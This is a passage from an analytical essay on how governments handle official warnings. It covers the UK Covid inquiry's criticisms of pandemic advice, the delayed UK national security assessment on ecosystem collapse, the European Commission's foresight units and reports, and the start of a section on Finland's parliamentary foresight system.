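Exercise Alice, an earlier and smaller exercise held in February 2016, was closer to what happened in 2020. It simulated an outbreak of MERS, which is also caused by a coronavirus, with 50 confirmed cases. Participants asked how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people the year before. The exercise produced twelve actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department did not assign the actions to anyone, and never finished the paper or the comparison. The Local Government Association did not learn of Alice until autumn 2022.

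### What the inquiry found about advice

Hallett made three main criticisms of how government obtained scientific advice: advisers lacked the freedom to dissent, "groupthink" had affected their advice, and outsiders rarely challenged it. Her evidence is stronger for some of these criticisms than for others.

The scientists' complaints about their freedom were mostly about their committees' agendas. Peter Horby, who chaired NERVTAG, the government's advisory group on new respiratory viruses, said that the health department largely decided what the group discussed and did not encourage members to go further. Wendy Barclay, another member, said the group's assigned tasks left no time for "the unexpected". Andrew Pollard chaired the committee on vaccination, which had the expertise to consider pandemics other than influenza, but as far as he knew nobody had asked it to.

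Jonathan Van-Tam, Horby's predecessor, defended the arrangement, saying that an advisory committee exists to answer the government's questions. Whitty preferred committees to spend about a fifth of their time on questions the government had not asked, and Hallett agreed with him. But Whitty would have been very surprised if, between emergencies, a committee had proposed studying lockdowns without a request from a senior politician or someone similar.

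The evidence for groupthink is weaker than one would expect from the number of witnesses who blamed it. They were nine individuals and one professional institute, and included a former prime minister, a former chancellor and a former health secretary. The explanation is convenient for people who were in charge because it spreads the blame widely. Jenny Harries, head of the UK Health Security Agency, and the historian Claas Kirchhelle rejected it. Kirchhelle argued that the weaknesses were well known and that officials had failed to act because institutional memory was selective. Hallett herself concedes that groupthink only describes an outcome.

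She does identify three mistaken beliefs that the Cabinet Office, the health department and the devolved governments shared. They thought that Britain was well prepared, that preparing for influenza would be enough for any pandemic, and that they did not need to study in advance how to suppress a virus. Groupthink may explain the second and third, but the first contradicted a finding the government already had in writing. In 2018, after the Cygnus report, the government published a strategy that called Britain's planning "globally renowned".

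The lack of outside challenge is easier to show. The secretariat did not commission an external review of its security risk assessment until January 2021, when it asked the Royal Academy of Engineering for one. "Challenge groups" had commented on earlier editions, but at least one had little say in what it examined. Neither the secretariat nor anyone else inspected departments to see whether they were ready. Departments and local responders largely assessed themselves.

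### A statutory body, and the panels that replaced it

Hallett wanted Parliament to create an independent body that would assess the country's readiness, give strategic advice and consult local and voluntary groups. She asked for an interim version within a year. Ministers would still have sponsored the body and been able to commission work from it, but a law would have established it and set its duties. Its assessments of readiness would have been the kind of finding that Oliver Letwin declined in 2014 to promise to publish.

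The UK government replied in January 2025 that independent advice was essential but that it needed more time to decide how to provide it. Markson (2025), in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, took this as a refusal. By July ministers had refused explicitly, saying in the Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) that a new statutory body was unnecessary. Instead, they would tell the UK Resilience Academy, which trains people for emergencies, to convene expert panels on each of the gravest risks in turn. Each panel would have a chair from outside government, examine plans and interview officials, and the government would publish its conclusions, subject to security classification. Work was due to begin in April 2026. According to Parallel Parliament's *UK Resilience Academy* (2026), the minister Dan Jarvis still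 described the panels that month as the answer to Hallett's recommendation.

An outside chair and published conclusions would address much of the criticism. But the academy takes its instructions from the Cabinet Office, whose planning the panels will examine. A future government could also stop convening panels without Parliament's approval, perhaps after a panel had embarrassed it.

Ministers accepted more of the criticism of the advisory committees. They promised eight standing expert groups for the risk assessment, which would have independent chairs, set their own agendas and be told what was done with their advice. Five of the groups existed by July 2025. The government kept the reasonable worst case as its main benchmark but promised to give other scenarios more prominence.

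The government is still slow to publish reports on its pandemic exercises. In autumn 2025 it held another national exercise, Pegasus, using an invented enterovirus rather than influenza (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Hallett had asked for reports within three months of an exercise, and ministers had said they might need twelve. The full Pegasus report is due in winter 2026, more than a year after the main exercise days, according to the UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which replaced a 2011 influenza strategy in March 2026. A further phase of the exercise, on recovery, is planned for 2026 and may explain some of the delay.

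### Suppressed, never sought or absent?

The inquiry's report describes no case in which a minister or official ordered a scientist to drop a warning about pandemics. Walport took his criticism of the risk assessment to the Prime Minister and stayed in his post for almost four more years. Public Health England put its worst finding near the front of its own report. Some advisers may have censored themselves without telling the inquiry, or without noticing, but on this evidence suppression was not the main problem.

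There is much better evidence that the government never sought dissent. Departments set narrow questions, the committees answered them, and no one was responsible for asking what had been left out. Dissent was also limited because experts across the Western world considered influenza the greatest pandemic threat, so a freer committee might have reached the same conclusion.

The subjects under discussion narrowed, but none of this establishes that advisers had become less willing to warn. Contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment and care homes came up in British exercises and reviews after SARS. Until 2012 a national panel assessed all emerging infections except pandemic influenza. NERVTAG, founded in 2014, dealt only with respiratory viruses and did not advise on hypothetical ones. Fading memories and the mildness of swine flu explain this narrowing at least as well as political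 pressure does. A unit can therefore lose some of its capacity to warn without political pressure, and moving it further from ministers would not necessarily help.

### How much of this is hindsight?

Hallett and her staff read the files knowing which virus had come, and so what to look for. Hallett accepts that influenza was and remains the greatest pandemic risk, and that it was rational to plan for it alongside a smaller outbreak like SARS. Ministers also had some outside support for their confidence, because an international index of health security ranked Britain second in the world in 2019. Letwin told Hallett that no amount of horizon scanning would prevent surprises.

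Hindsight also affects her argument about money. She says that a testing and tracing system would plainly have been worth its cost, given the devastation caused by the lack of one. But a minister in 2016 had to allow for the chance that no pandemic would come. If the chance of a pandemic is 3% a year, a measure that would save £10 billion in one is worth at most £300 million a year.

By the same reasoning, some of the spending was very low. Between 2009 and January 2020 the government committed about £3.8 million to "hibernated" research, studies designed to start as soon as an outbreak begins. That is roughly £380,000 a year, which would pay for itself if it saved £13 million in a pandemic. A coronavirus outbreak was also a known possibility. SARS and MERS had both caused deadly outbreaks, and in 2018 the World Health Organization added an unknown "Disease X" to its list of research priorities.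 South Korea and Taiwan had learned from their own outbreaks and expanded testing quickly in 2020. Singapore, which had also experienced SARS and had a foresight unit close to its prime minister, had a more mixed record.

About three years before Covid-19, Public Health England concluded from Cygnus that Britain was not ready even for an influenza pandemic, the kind the government had chosen to prepare for.

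### Where the warnings were lost

The warning about influenza got through the choice of topic, drafting and, as far as the evidence shows, clearance. It failed at release and uptake. The public and many care providers did not see the report for about three years, and ministers and officials who had it left most of the work unfinished. Earlier publication might have helped, since care providers and councils would have had reason to ask what was happening to the recommendations on social care.

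The warning that some other virus might cause a pandemic was mostly lost before the release stage. The government did not ask its expert committees to pursue the possibility when topics were chosen, and the health department replaced an admitted unknown with a small number during drafting. The practical lessons from Exercise Alice remained, but they also failed at the release and uptake stages.

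## Britain's withheld assessment of ecosystem collapse

Public Health England's warning about influenza stayed out of public view until a newspaper obtained a copy. In October 2025 the British government again held back a stark warning by its own officials, cancelling the launch of an assessment of how the collapse of forests, reefs and other ecosystems could threaten national security. A 14-page version came out three months later, after a campaigner used freedom of information law. Journalists have described a longer and more alarming text, which the government had not released by September 2026.

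### Who wrote it

The Joint Intelligence Organisation, a team in the Cabinet Office, compiles Britain's intelligence assessments from secret material, diplomatic reporting and outside research. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which Jon Day chaired when he reviewed horizon scanning, endorses them before they go to ministers. Governments do not usually publish the assessments, as Ares, Morter and Bolton explain in *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and UK national security* (2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs.

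No minister has confirmed that the committee prepared this assessment. The BBC's *Nature loss is a national security risk, intelligence group warns* attributed it to the committee, with contributions from across government, but named no source. The assessment also includes confidence ratings of the kind intelligence analysts use, which RUSI's *We Need to Talk About Ecosystem Collapse* treats as a clue to who wrote it.

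Officially, the environment department, Defra, published the assessment. The Environmental Audit Committee's *National security assessment and COP-17* (2026) records Mary Creagh, the nature minister, telling MPs that it belonged to no single department. She did not know who had commissioned it and believed it predated the Labour government. The Cabinet Office had told the same MPs that it was a Defra publication. Whichever team wrote it, officials were warning the government they worked for.

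### From the cancelled launch to the information request

The launch was due at a London event on 9 October 2025. The day before, The Guardian's *National security threatened by climate crisis, UK intelligence chiefs due to warn* reported that the government had halted it, and that some people feared the Prime Minister's office was responsible. The Times reported that Number 10 had vetoed publication at the last minute because officials thought the report too negative. Both newspapers relied on unnamed sources. The BBC later put the Times account to a government source, also unnamed, who did not dispute it. These reports are fairly good evidence that the order came from Number 10, but nobody has confirmed it on the record.

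The evidence about motive is weaker. Murray, in *Government accused of 'suppressing' report warning of catastrophic climate risks*, mentions reports that Number 10 staff disliked a warning that tropical deforestation could raise British food prices. One of The Guardian's sources thought the government did not want to face the issues, and the newspaper pointed to the government's cuts in overseas aid. The timing was also awkward, because Brazil was about to host a climate summit and launch a fund for tropical forests, to which Britain then committed no public money. Any of these could have been the reason. In its statement that week, the government listed its work on food and climate but did not explain the delay.

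Ruth Chambers of the think tank Green Alliance read about the suppression and asked for the report. In Green Alliance's *The national security assessment on ecosystem collapse is a government wake-up call*, she says the government first refused on grounds of national security. She asked it to reconsider, which gave it until 20 January 2026 to respond. On that day it published the 14-page report on its website, without alerting journalists, and told her it had published what she wanted. Chambers had not expected to succeed. She suspects that officials who favoured publication used her request to persuade their colleagues.

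By publishing on the deadline, the government avoided having to defend its refusal, which would have been difficult. If Chambers had requested the 14 pages, officials published the same document they had said would endanger national security if released. The balance of risks may have changed in the meantime, but ministers have not said so. If she had requested a longer document, officials had still not given it to her. Chambers has since asked whether the published text is the one that existed when she made her request.

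### What the published version concludes

The UK government's *National security assessment on global ecosystems (accessible version)* (2026) contains seven main judgements, each with a confidence rating that shows how solid the analysts think its basis is.

| Judgement | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The decline of ecosystems threatens British security and prosperity, and is highly likely to continue to 2050 and beyond without major intervention | High |
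| Instability, conflict, migration and competition for resources are likely to follow | Moderate |
| The loss of the ecosystems that matter most to Britain would very probably cause water shortages, much lower crop yields and new diseases | High |
| Every critical ecosystem is on a path to collapse | High |
| There is a realistic possibility that some begin to collapse from 2030 and others from 2050 | Low |
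| All countries are exposed, and some are likely to act to secure their own food and water | Moderate |
| Britain would be unlikely to maintain its food security if collapse made countries compete for food, unless it became much more resilient | Moderate |

The critical ecosystems are the Amazon and Congo rainforests, the northern forests of Russia and Canada, the Himalayas, and the coral reefs and mangroves of South East Asia. In the assessment, "highly likely" means about 80 to 90%, and "realistic possibility" means about 40% to just under 50%. Confidence in the dates is low because the causes interact and data are scarce, especially for the Congo. The Amazon, for example, is likely to collapse once people have cleared 20 to 25% of it, if warming and fires continue, though the true threshold could be higher or lower. They have cleared 17% so far.

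The judgements are stated boldly, the fourth perhaps too boldly. In their notes on confidence, the analysts claim high confidence that every critical ecosystem is *degrading*, and in the main text they describe a path to collapse only if current rates of loss continue, a condition the summary omits.

Ministers have played down the findings by calling the assessment a planning tool. Ares and colleagues quote Baroness Hayman, an environment minister, telling the Lords in February that it was "not a prediction". She had some grounds, because the analysts say they assessed a reasonable worst case, the same approach that planners used for pandemics. But a statement that something is 80 to 90% likely to continue until 2050 is a prediction. Mixing the two makes it hard to tell which passages describe the worst case and which describe what the analysts expect.

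The judgement on food also concerns Britain's own preparedness. Britain imports 40% of its food, and the analysts wrote that it could not feed itself without "very substantial price increases". This warning about food prices reached the public, although it was reportedly part of what had worried Number 10. A Defra spokesperson responded that Britain "remains one of the most food-secure nations in the world".

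Seddon (2026), in *Ecosystem collapse recognised as a critical national security issue by UK government*, thought the assessment was new because it treated the loss of nature as a security threat. Scientists had already been documenting many of the physical risks for years. If the assessment had stayed secret, the public would still have known about the danger, but not that the government's own security analysts took it so seriously.

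### What the longer version reportedly contains

Three days after the release, The Times reported that it had seen a fuller internal version. In February, ITV News' *Nature loss could cost twice as much as the financial crash* (2026) described extracts that its journalists had seen. The government has not acknowledged the document, but Toby Perkins, who chairs the Environmental Audit Committee, told Creagh in July that many of those present had already seen a leaked copy.

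Some of the reported omissions concern other countries. The published version warns in general terms that conflict between states will become more likely. According to both outlets, the longer version warns that shrinking Himalayan rivers would "almost certainly" raise tensions between China, India and Pakistan, and with them the threat of nuclear war. It reportedly also warns that NATO might be drawn into fighting over farmland in Ukraine and Russia.

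Others concern Britain itself. The public text places political polarisation in areas short of food and water. The longer text reportedly links failing rainforests and rivers to migration into Europe, and that migration to "more polarised and populist politics in the UK". It also covers eco-terrorism in Britain and the possibility of a hostile state targeting the British food system. ITV News reports that it also mentions anthrax escaping from thawing ground, which could cause "mass mortality" in the worst case.

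In one place, readers can see almost exactly which sentence was cut. The public version puts the value of ecosystems to Britain at £87 billion in 2022, or 3% of GDP. Reddmonitor's *How the UK government suppressed, then ignored, its own report* quotes an extract with the same figure, followed by a warning that environmental damage could leave annual GDP 12% lower by 2030 than it would otherwise have been. The second figure was hardly a secret, since Oxford's Environmental Change Institute had publicised an estimate of 12% in 2024, from a study that Defra and the Treasury helped to direct. Officials may have doubted the number, or may not have wanted it in a national security assessment.

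Press accounts sometimes exaggerate the difference between the two versions. Murray reports that the longer version covers Britain's reliance on imported food and South American animal feed, but the published version covers both too. It also gives 2030 as a possible start date for the collapse of the northern forests.

It isn't clear who removed the starker passages, or when. Creagh told MPs that documents go through many drafts and that the government had published "version 32". Perkins did not believe the public text was simply a later draft. Andrea Ledward, a Defra director, said officials had always prepared it for the public, and the information request had affected only the timing. There is some support for her account in the text, which relies on research from 2023 and has a note that a newer version has appeared "since the drafting of this report", so officials probably did not write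 it from scratch in January.

If Ledward is right, Number 10 may have blocked the mild version in October. The analysts could have left out the nuclear passage when they wrote for a wider audience, or someone could have removed it during clearance.

### Parliament asks for the full text

In February, Creagh described the assessment as "routine cross-government resilience planning" in *Ecology* (Creagh, 2026), a written answer to an MP who had asked about delays. Richard Nugee, a retired lieutenant general who had led a climate review for the Ministry of Defence, disagreed. In May he told the Environmental Audit Committee that the assessment was "seminal" because the intelligence community had written it, rather than a single department.

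By then the committee had asked to read the full version in confidence, but officials refused. The Cabinet Office also declined to send a minister to the July hearing, where Creagh said that by convention she could not discuss how such assessments were made or their different versions. In a letter of 14 July (Environmental Audit Committee, *Letter from the Under Secretary of State for Nature*, 2026), she rejected the suggestion that the government had briefed journalists on material it was withholding from MPs, and wrote that the published findings were "stark enough".

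MPs debated the assessment on 3 September. Green Alliance's *Biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and UK national security* (2026), a briefing for the debate, urged them to ask ministers to publish the whole text or explain why not. Keir Starmer's office had reportedly begun the refusal to publish it in full, but Andy Burnham had replaced him as Prime Minister by the time of the debate. According to Novara Media's *Zack Polanski Demands Full Release of Report Warning of Ecosystem Collapse* (2026), the Green Party leader was still calling for the full version on 9 September, so the refusal had continued under Burnham.

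### The case for secrecy

The government says, as a general policy, that it does not comment on reports about internal analysis and that it withholds details where disclosure could harm national security, foreign relations or the integrity of assessments. All three concerns are reasonable. Publishing an official judgement that three nuclear powers may fight one another could cause a diplomatic row, and a detailed account of weak points in the food supply could help an enemy.

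Secrecy can also make analysts more candid, because officials have a reason to soften a paragraph they expect foreign governments and newspapers to read. If the government had to publish every assessment, officials might therefore soften warnings while drafting instead of withholding them afterwards, and outsiders could not see what had changed.

Nugee defended withholding the full assessment by citing his own 120-page climate report for the Ministry of Defence. The ministry never published that report, but it published an accurate synopsis with all the important points and then acted on them. He supposed that the ecosystem assessment might be similar, and doubted that the missing detail mattered much. Sarah Redicker, a social scientist at the University of Exeter, agreed with much of this but wanted to see the evidence for the stronger claims. Georgina Chandler of the Zoological Society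 of London added that nobody could judge whether a summary was faithful without seeing the original.

These arguments justify some of the omissions better than others. Diplomacy could explain the silence about India and Pakistan, but it is harder to see how a sentence about British populism would damage a foreign relationship. The arguments also don't explain why MPs could not read the text in confidence. They are weakest as a defence of the October cancellation. If the launch was for the short version, it would have released the same material that the government published in January, and ministers have not identified any harm from that publication.

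Laurie Laybourn, who runs a think tank on climate risks, described to the committee a "delayed disclosure trap", in which a government that conceals a growing threat has more to admit the next time, and so more reason to stay silent.

### Would the next authors write it?

Authors working inside government wrote a stark warning, and the government stopped its release. This counts against the idea that officials cannot bring themselves to write such warnings, but it leaves open what they will write next time. Even if nobody is punished, analysts can learn that a blunt report may have its launch cancelled and that no department will admit to owning it afterwards. Halting a publication, as the American government has also done to the centre that tests AI models for it, could therefore affect how later reports are written.

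The nearest thing to evidence of such an effect is what happened to Defra's futures team, civil servants who studied long-term risks. Caroline Lucas, a former Green Party leader who wants the assessment published in full, describes it in The Nerve. Before the 2024 election, the team wrote a report for the incoming government warning that British food security was "at risk of catastrophic failure", possibly within the decade. Officials left the report out of the handover documents, and the team no longer exists. Creagh told the Environmental Audit Committee that the report was early work from 2022, unfinished and unchecked, and that she was "not impressed". Lucas does not claim that anyone closed the team because of what it wrote, but other officials might still draw that conclusion.

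Some evidence points the other way. In June 2026 ministers set up a temporary taskforce on the security risks of climate change and nature loss, with Nugee among its members, and the government has invited bids for a three-year research programme that will include early warning systems. The Ministry of Defence said in Pollard (2026), *National Security*, that it was building the assessment into its planning. Someone close to the report was also willing to tell The Times that the government was "hiding the true danger", though such leaks may persuade ministers to show the next draft to fewer people.

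Officials may also be discouraged if their warnings change nothing. In July an MP asked Ros Eales, a Foreign Office director, for concrete ways the assessment had changed British diplomacy. She listed work on forests, oceans and water that matched the assessment's priorities, but named no change it had caused. Another MP cited a report in The Times that the government had cut its funding for a Congo Basin forest programme by 79%. Creagh replied that public money could not do everything. Earlier in the hearing, she had said that the government had been acting on nature loss from its first day and had not waited for the assessment.

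None of this shows whether the authors have become more cautious. New research shows that officials may still study the subject, but not how frankly they will write about it. No one has published interviews with the authors or compared the assessment with a later one. The taskforce may provide the first comparison, if it publishes its findings. Green Alliance suggested asking in the September debate how transparent the taskforce's work would be.

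## The European Commission's foresight units

Other British officials may have learned to be careful from the end of Defra's futures team. The European Commission is a reasonable place to look for the same effect because it has replaced its in-house foresight unit four times since 1989, usually soon after a new president arrived. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, which the European Parliament and national governments then amend and adopt. Its president leads a College of 27 commissioners, one from each member state, and has usually kept a small team of advisers to think further ahead than the departments do.

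### A new unit for almost every president

Jacques Delors founded the Forward Studies Unit in 1989. Giles Merritt, a former Financial Times correspondent who founded the think tank Friends of Europe, has watched these units for decades. He writes in *Long-term EU thinking* that Delors placed the unit inside his private office and that it most liked to challenge conventional thinking. The unit continued after Delors left office, and in 1999 it published *Scenarios Europe 2010*, a working paper that described five futures for the Union, including one with unrest and armed conflict in neighbouring countries.

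Romano Prodi turned the unit into a Group of Policy Advisers in 2000, which became the Bureau of European Policy Advisers under José Manuel Barroso. In 2014 Jean-Claude Juncker replaced the bureau with the European Political Strategy Centre, which bypassed the usual reporting lines and advised the Commission's leadership directly. Its head, Ann Mettler, came from outside the Commission, and Merritt credits the centre with "incisive and forthright analysis". Ursula von der Leyen scrapped it when she took over in 2019, and Merritt says nobody has satisfactorily explained why. Her own service is called IDEA, short for Inspire, Debate, Engage and Accelerate Action.

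Merritt thinks IDEA has achieved little, but he bases this on its website. He also guesses that Barroso's bureau lacked influence because so many of its staff were Portuguese. New leaders commonly want their own advisers, so the closures are poor evidence that anyone was punishing a unit for its views.

They do show that the units' freedom came from the president. Delors's advisers could attack conventional wisdom because he enjoyed hearing it attacked, but no charter obliged later presidents to tolerate the same thing. Staff in such a unit have much more reason to please the current president than the next one, whom they cannot identify.

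### The chief scientific adviser

Juncker's reorganisation in 2014 also ended the post of Chief Scientific Adviser. Barroso had created it, and the molecular biologist Anne Glover had held it since January 2012. In July 2014 Greenpeace and eight other campaign groups urged Juncker to abolish it. They argued that the post gave one person too much influence, that Glover's advice to the president was secret, and that she had been one-sided in public about the safety of genetically modified crops. Scientific organisations wrote to defend her because they feared that politicians would learn to drop advisers whose evidence annoyed a lobby.

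The Commission confirmed in November that the post no longer existed. It said the post had ended along with Barroso's bureau, and that Juncker valued independent scientific advice but had not decided how to organise it. Many scientists thought the campaigners had won. The timing is as consistent with the Commission's account as with theirs, because Juncker closed the whole bureau.

Glover's controversial statements about genetically modified crops were reassurances, so her case is more about an adviser's freedom to speak candidly than about freedom to warn. A complaint she had made publicly in May 2014 is more relevant to warnings. She said that Commission departments sometimes looked for evidence to fit a political decision, and that consultants who wanted repeat business were unlikely to tell them the idea was bad. This would count as docility in the terms of the Dutch study of the WODC.

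The campaigners had a point about secrecy, because the public could not know of any unwelcome warnings Glover gave Barroso in private, or ask what he did about them. In 2015 the Commission instead set up a group of seven scientists, which publishes its opinions. It is harder to remove seven people than one over an awkward finding, though a group may also take longer to reach such a finding.

### Who does the work now

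Von der Leyen moved foresight out of the president's think tank and into the permanent administration. According to *Strategic foresight*, the Commission's guide to the present system, two departments are in charge. The Secretariat-General, which coordinates the Commission's work for the president, runs the process, and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, supplies the methods. A network links all the other departments, and each member state names a "Minister for the Future" to an informal group that meets at least once a year. The guide does not list IDEA among the key actors.

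This arrangement should survive a change of president better than a personal think tank would. The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, supports it in *From foresight to forethought*, arguing that whether foresight succeeds depends on its place in the policy process and that the Commission's long mandates let officials think further ahead. But foresight has lost political rank. Von der Leyen gave it to a vice-president in 2019, and it now belongs to the Commissioner for Intergenerational Fairness, Youth, Culture and Sport.

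The Joint Research Centre can be blunt. Merritt quotes its warning that, on present trends, the richest 0.1% of people would own more than the global middle class by mid-century. He contrasts this with its report on ageing in Europe, which he thinks ended lamely with the statement that policy has "a limited ability to affect demographic trends". He suspects the Commission of avoiding subjects that could draw it into political conflict. That is possible, since ageing raises the question of pensions, which national governments want to keep under their own control, but the statement about demographic trends may also be true.

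The European Strategy and Policy Analysis System, or ESPAS, brings together officials from several EU institutions to study long-term trends. It grew out of a trial from 2010 to 2014. ESPAS records that the European Parliament wanted the work to continue because it would provide "independent, high-quality" analysis across the institutions. Because the institutions share ESPAS, it is harder for any one of them to suppress a finding. However, all the partners are official bodies, and at one stage the head of the Commission's strategy centre chaired the steering group.

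### The annual reports

EUbusiness' *First annual Strategic Foresight Report* (2020) announced the Commission's series of Strategic Foresight Reports that September, and the Commission has published one most years since. Commissioners adopt each report as a formal communication to Parliament and the member states, which gives foresight an official standing that the Forward Studies Unit's working papers never had. Each report therefore states the Commission's own position, so the people responsible for a current policy would have to approve any sentence against it.

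The reports' subjects have followed the political agenda closely. The 2020 report covered resilience after Covid-19, and the 2021 report covered the EU's capacity to act without depending on others. The 2022 report covered how the green and digital transitions, two of von der Leyen's main projects, could help each other, and the 2023 report covered sustainability and well-being. A report on the green transition could still conclude that the transition was failing, so the choice of subjects does not establish whether the writers held back.

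The European Commission's *2025 Strategic Foresight Report* (2025) allows a closer test. Its outlook is bleak enough that The Star's *Global order fracturing, status quo unlikely to return, EU warns* (2025) took it as a sign that the rules-based international order was ending. Extreme weather and other climate-related events cost the EU €738 billion between 1980 and 2023, and 22% of those losses came in the last three years of that period. By 2040 the EU will have 17 million fewer people of working age than in 2023. Three American companies control about 70% of its cloud computing infrastructure. The Commission also wants systematic checks on the most advanced AI models for misuse and misalignment, meaning behaviour their makers did not intend. The EU's AI Act gives a panel of independent scientists a role in this field.

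Few of these warnings would embarrass the Commission. The threats come mostly from Russia, foreign companies, the climate or demography, and the remedies are largely measures it was already proposing. The report calls for a simpler, more focused EU budget, citing the Commission's own proposal. It describes the Savings and Investments Union, a Commission plan to channel savings into European companies, as "essential". It also praises the planned AI Gigafactories and asks for more simplification of EU rules. Foresight is supposed to inform the Commission's strategies, but this report took much of its information from them, and its footnote on sources begins with recent strategies and the reports behind them.

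Two passages are more self-critical. One concedes that the EU's approach to data and technology "can hinder innovation and market entry". This admission suited a Commission that was already cutting regulation. By November 2026 it had proposed twelve "omnibus" packages, each amending several laws at once, and its *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) estimates that these and related measures could save €22.3 billion a year.

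The other passage describes progress towards the EU's environmental objectives as "still insufficient". This fits less comfortably with Commission policy, because the Commission has since chosen environmental law as one of the areas to simplify. The 2025 report recommends more simplification without discussing whether it might slow progress further, which a bolder report would have done.

The report does depart from the Commission's programme in one respect, by giving social problems more room. Four of its eight areas for action are well-being, education, democracy and fairness between generations. In *The policy priorities of the von der Leyen II Commission* (2026), the European Parliament's research service counted more than 400 initiatives announced by the end of August 2026. Almost half come under prosperity and competitiveness, and only one in ten under social fairness. The comparison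 is inexact, because the two lists measure different things and education is mainly a national responsibility.

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an official advisory body of employers, unions and civil society groups, criticised the Commission's report in an opinion adopted in March 2026 by 184 votes to none, with three abstentions. In that opinion, *Strategic Foresight Report 2025* (2026), the committee called the Commission's report "too close to existing political trajectories". It wanted the Commission to present several divergent futures, test its policies against the worst of them and explain how it had challenged its own assumptions. It also complained that the report discussed threats to democracy without examining whether the EU's own institutions would cope. The committee had its own interests to promote, since it also asked for a permanent role in the process.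 But its main criticism is easy to confirm from the Commission's text, which has a single vision of 2040 and no scenario in which the Commission's plans fail.

The strangest possibilities appear in four boxes, which draw on horizon scanning led by ESPAS. They include a cartel that controls critical raw materials, tests of solar geoengineering (technology to dim sunlight), and the use of data from people's nervous systems to steer their political behaviour. The recommendations address raw materials and solar geoengineering, but not neural data.

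The Commission would reply that it never presented this report as a full foresight exercise, since it calls the report "transitional", the first of a new mandate, and promises that editions from 2026 will explore alternative futures. According to Europalov's *Strategisk fremsynsrapport 2026 for EUs politikkutvikling*, the Commission took comments until January 2026 on a report about the EU's long-term role in the world. Scenarios in which current policies go wrong would be better evidence of willingness to warn than another bleak description of other actors.

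### Foresight in the drafting of laws

A weak annual report would matter less if foresight changed laws while officials were still writing them. Commission officials prepare an impact assessment for major proposals. According to Bruegel, another Brussels think tank, it sets out the options and analyses their economic, social and environmental effects. Officials later evaluate how the law has worked. In 2021 the Commission tried to build foresight into this process.

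De Vito and Taffoni (2023) explain in *Strategic Foresight and Policy Evaluation* how officials use megatrends, large slow changes such as ageing, to help define the problem that a law should solve. Officials can then test each option against several scenarios. An option that works only if the future resembles the present should look worse in this test, even if a commissioner favours it. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, also checks the foresight.

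In 2022 the Board found that eighteen assessments had considered foresight adequately. De Vito and Taffoni do not give the total, and an assessment can contain an adequate section on megatrends even if nobody changed the proposal because of it. They conclude more broadly that governments use foresight in a "piecemeal" way, mostly when setting agendas and designing policies. They base this on earlier research on governments in general and did not trace individual EU laws, so it is better evidence of patchy uptake among governments generally than of the extent of the problem in Brussels. They also found that the Commission's guidance provides much less help with evaluating existing laws. This gap matters because evaluation is where officials could discover that somebody had foreseen a law's problems and been ignored.

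The Commission revised its rules again in April 2026. The main text of its *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) calls for laws that "embed anticipatory and long-term considerations", but does not mention foresight by name. More proposals are to have an impact assessment, and the Board will review a wider range of them, which could create more opportunities to use foresight. But the assessments will be shorter and concentrate on key impacts. In the most urgent cases, officials may skip the usual steps and publish a basic analysis up to three months after the proposal. That analysis must cover costs, benefits and consistency with climate goals, but need not test the proposal against different futures. By the time it is published, the Commission would already have committed itself to the proposal.

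"Political context" is one factor that can make a proposal urgent. The Commission promises to distinguish real urgency from "routine expediency" and to record every exemption, so outsiders will at least be able to count them.

### The warning about Russian gas

National governments can also ignore a warning that the Commission has accepted. In May 2014, two months after Russia annexed Crimea, the Commission published a European Energy Security Strategy. Russia was then supplying 39% of the EU's gas imports. That autumn the Commission published stress tests covering 38 European countries, which simulated a halt of up to six months in Russian deliveries. Several countries, including Finland and Estonia, would have lost at least 60% of the gas they needed if each country acted alone. If they all cooperated, households and other protected customers would still have had gas.

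The warning had some effect. A 2017 law required member states to help neighbours who ran short of gas. But in 2015 Gazprom and several western European companies had agreed to build Nord Stream 2, a second pair of pipelines from Russia to Germany, and the German government defended the project as a commercial matter. By 2021 Russia's share of EU gas imports had risen to about 45%. The following year Russia invaded Ukraine and cut most of its deliveries, and energy prices rose sharply.

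The Commission could not have prevented this alone, because the treaties let each country choose its own energy sources. The Commission's energy officials gave the warning when the Commission wanted a larger role in energy policy, so it took little courage and was less welcome in Berlin than in the president's office. The finding that cooperation would keep homes supplied may also have reassured governments that they could manage the risk. In its 2025 foresight report, the Commission lists the diversification of gas supplies during the crisis as an example of resilience, but omits the warning it gave eight years before the crisis.

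### Where the warnings were lost

The warning about gas was issued but not acted on, and the failure to act was mostly that of national governments. In 2024, a year without a foresight report, the EU's draft priorities for the next five years also omitted sustainability, although the annual reports had consistently recommended it (Euronews 2024). The Commission later kept its climate targets, so the advice was not entirely ignored.

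Warnings are lost from the Commission's annual foresight reports before publication. The 2025 report did not cover how current policies might fail, an omission in the choice of topic. It is hard to tell whether other warnings were lost in drafting or in clearance, because departments help write the text and commissioners adopt it. An official may have proposed a harsher passage on simplification and lost the argument, or may have expected to lose and not proposed it. The annual reports are at least released, whereas Glover's advice was confidential.

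Merritt's account and the 1999 scenarios suggest that the older units published livelier work, but they are too little evidence to prove that the Commission's forecasters have become more timid. The change in format may explain much of the difference, because a working paper commits only its authors, while all 27 commissioners have to stand behind an annual report.

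## Finland: foresight that answers to parliament

Finnish governments also have to publish a report about the future. A committee of the Eduskunta, Finland's single-chamber parliament, asks experts to examine each report and then replies in writing. Sitra, a public fund financed by its own investments, does separate foresight work and answers to parliament rather than to ministers. Finland is therefore the nearest thing to a comparison group for the British and European units. If dependence on ministers makes foresight units less willing to warn, warnings should be blunter in Finland.

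The system grew out of the recession of the early 1990s, when the Soviet Union's collapse ruined much of Finland's export trade. *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures* (Koskimaa and Raunio, 2023) describes how Eero Paloheimo, a Green MP and academic, persuaded 167 of the 200 MPs to sign a motion on foresight. He wanted the constitution to oblige every government to report on long-term challenges. The Constitutional Law Committee advised MPs to reject the idea, but they passed it as an ordinary resolution. The first Report on the Future appeared in 1993, and parliament set up a temporary Committee for the Future to answer it. The committee became permanent in 2000, after a vote of 96 to 73.

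### Who appoints and who pays

| | Legal basis | Money | Who is in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
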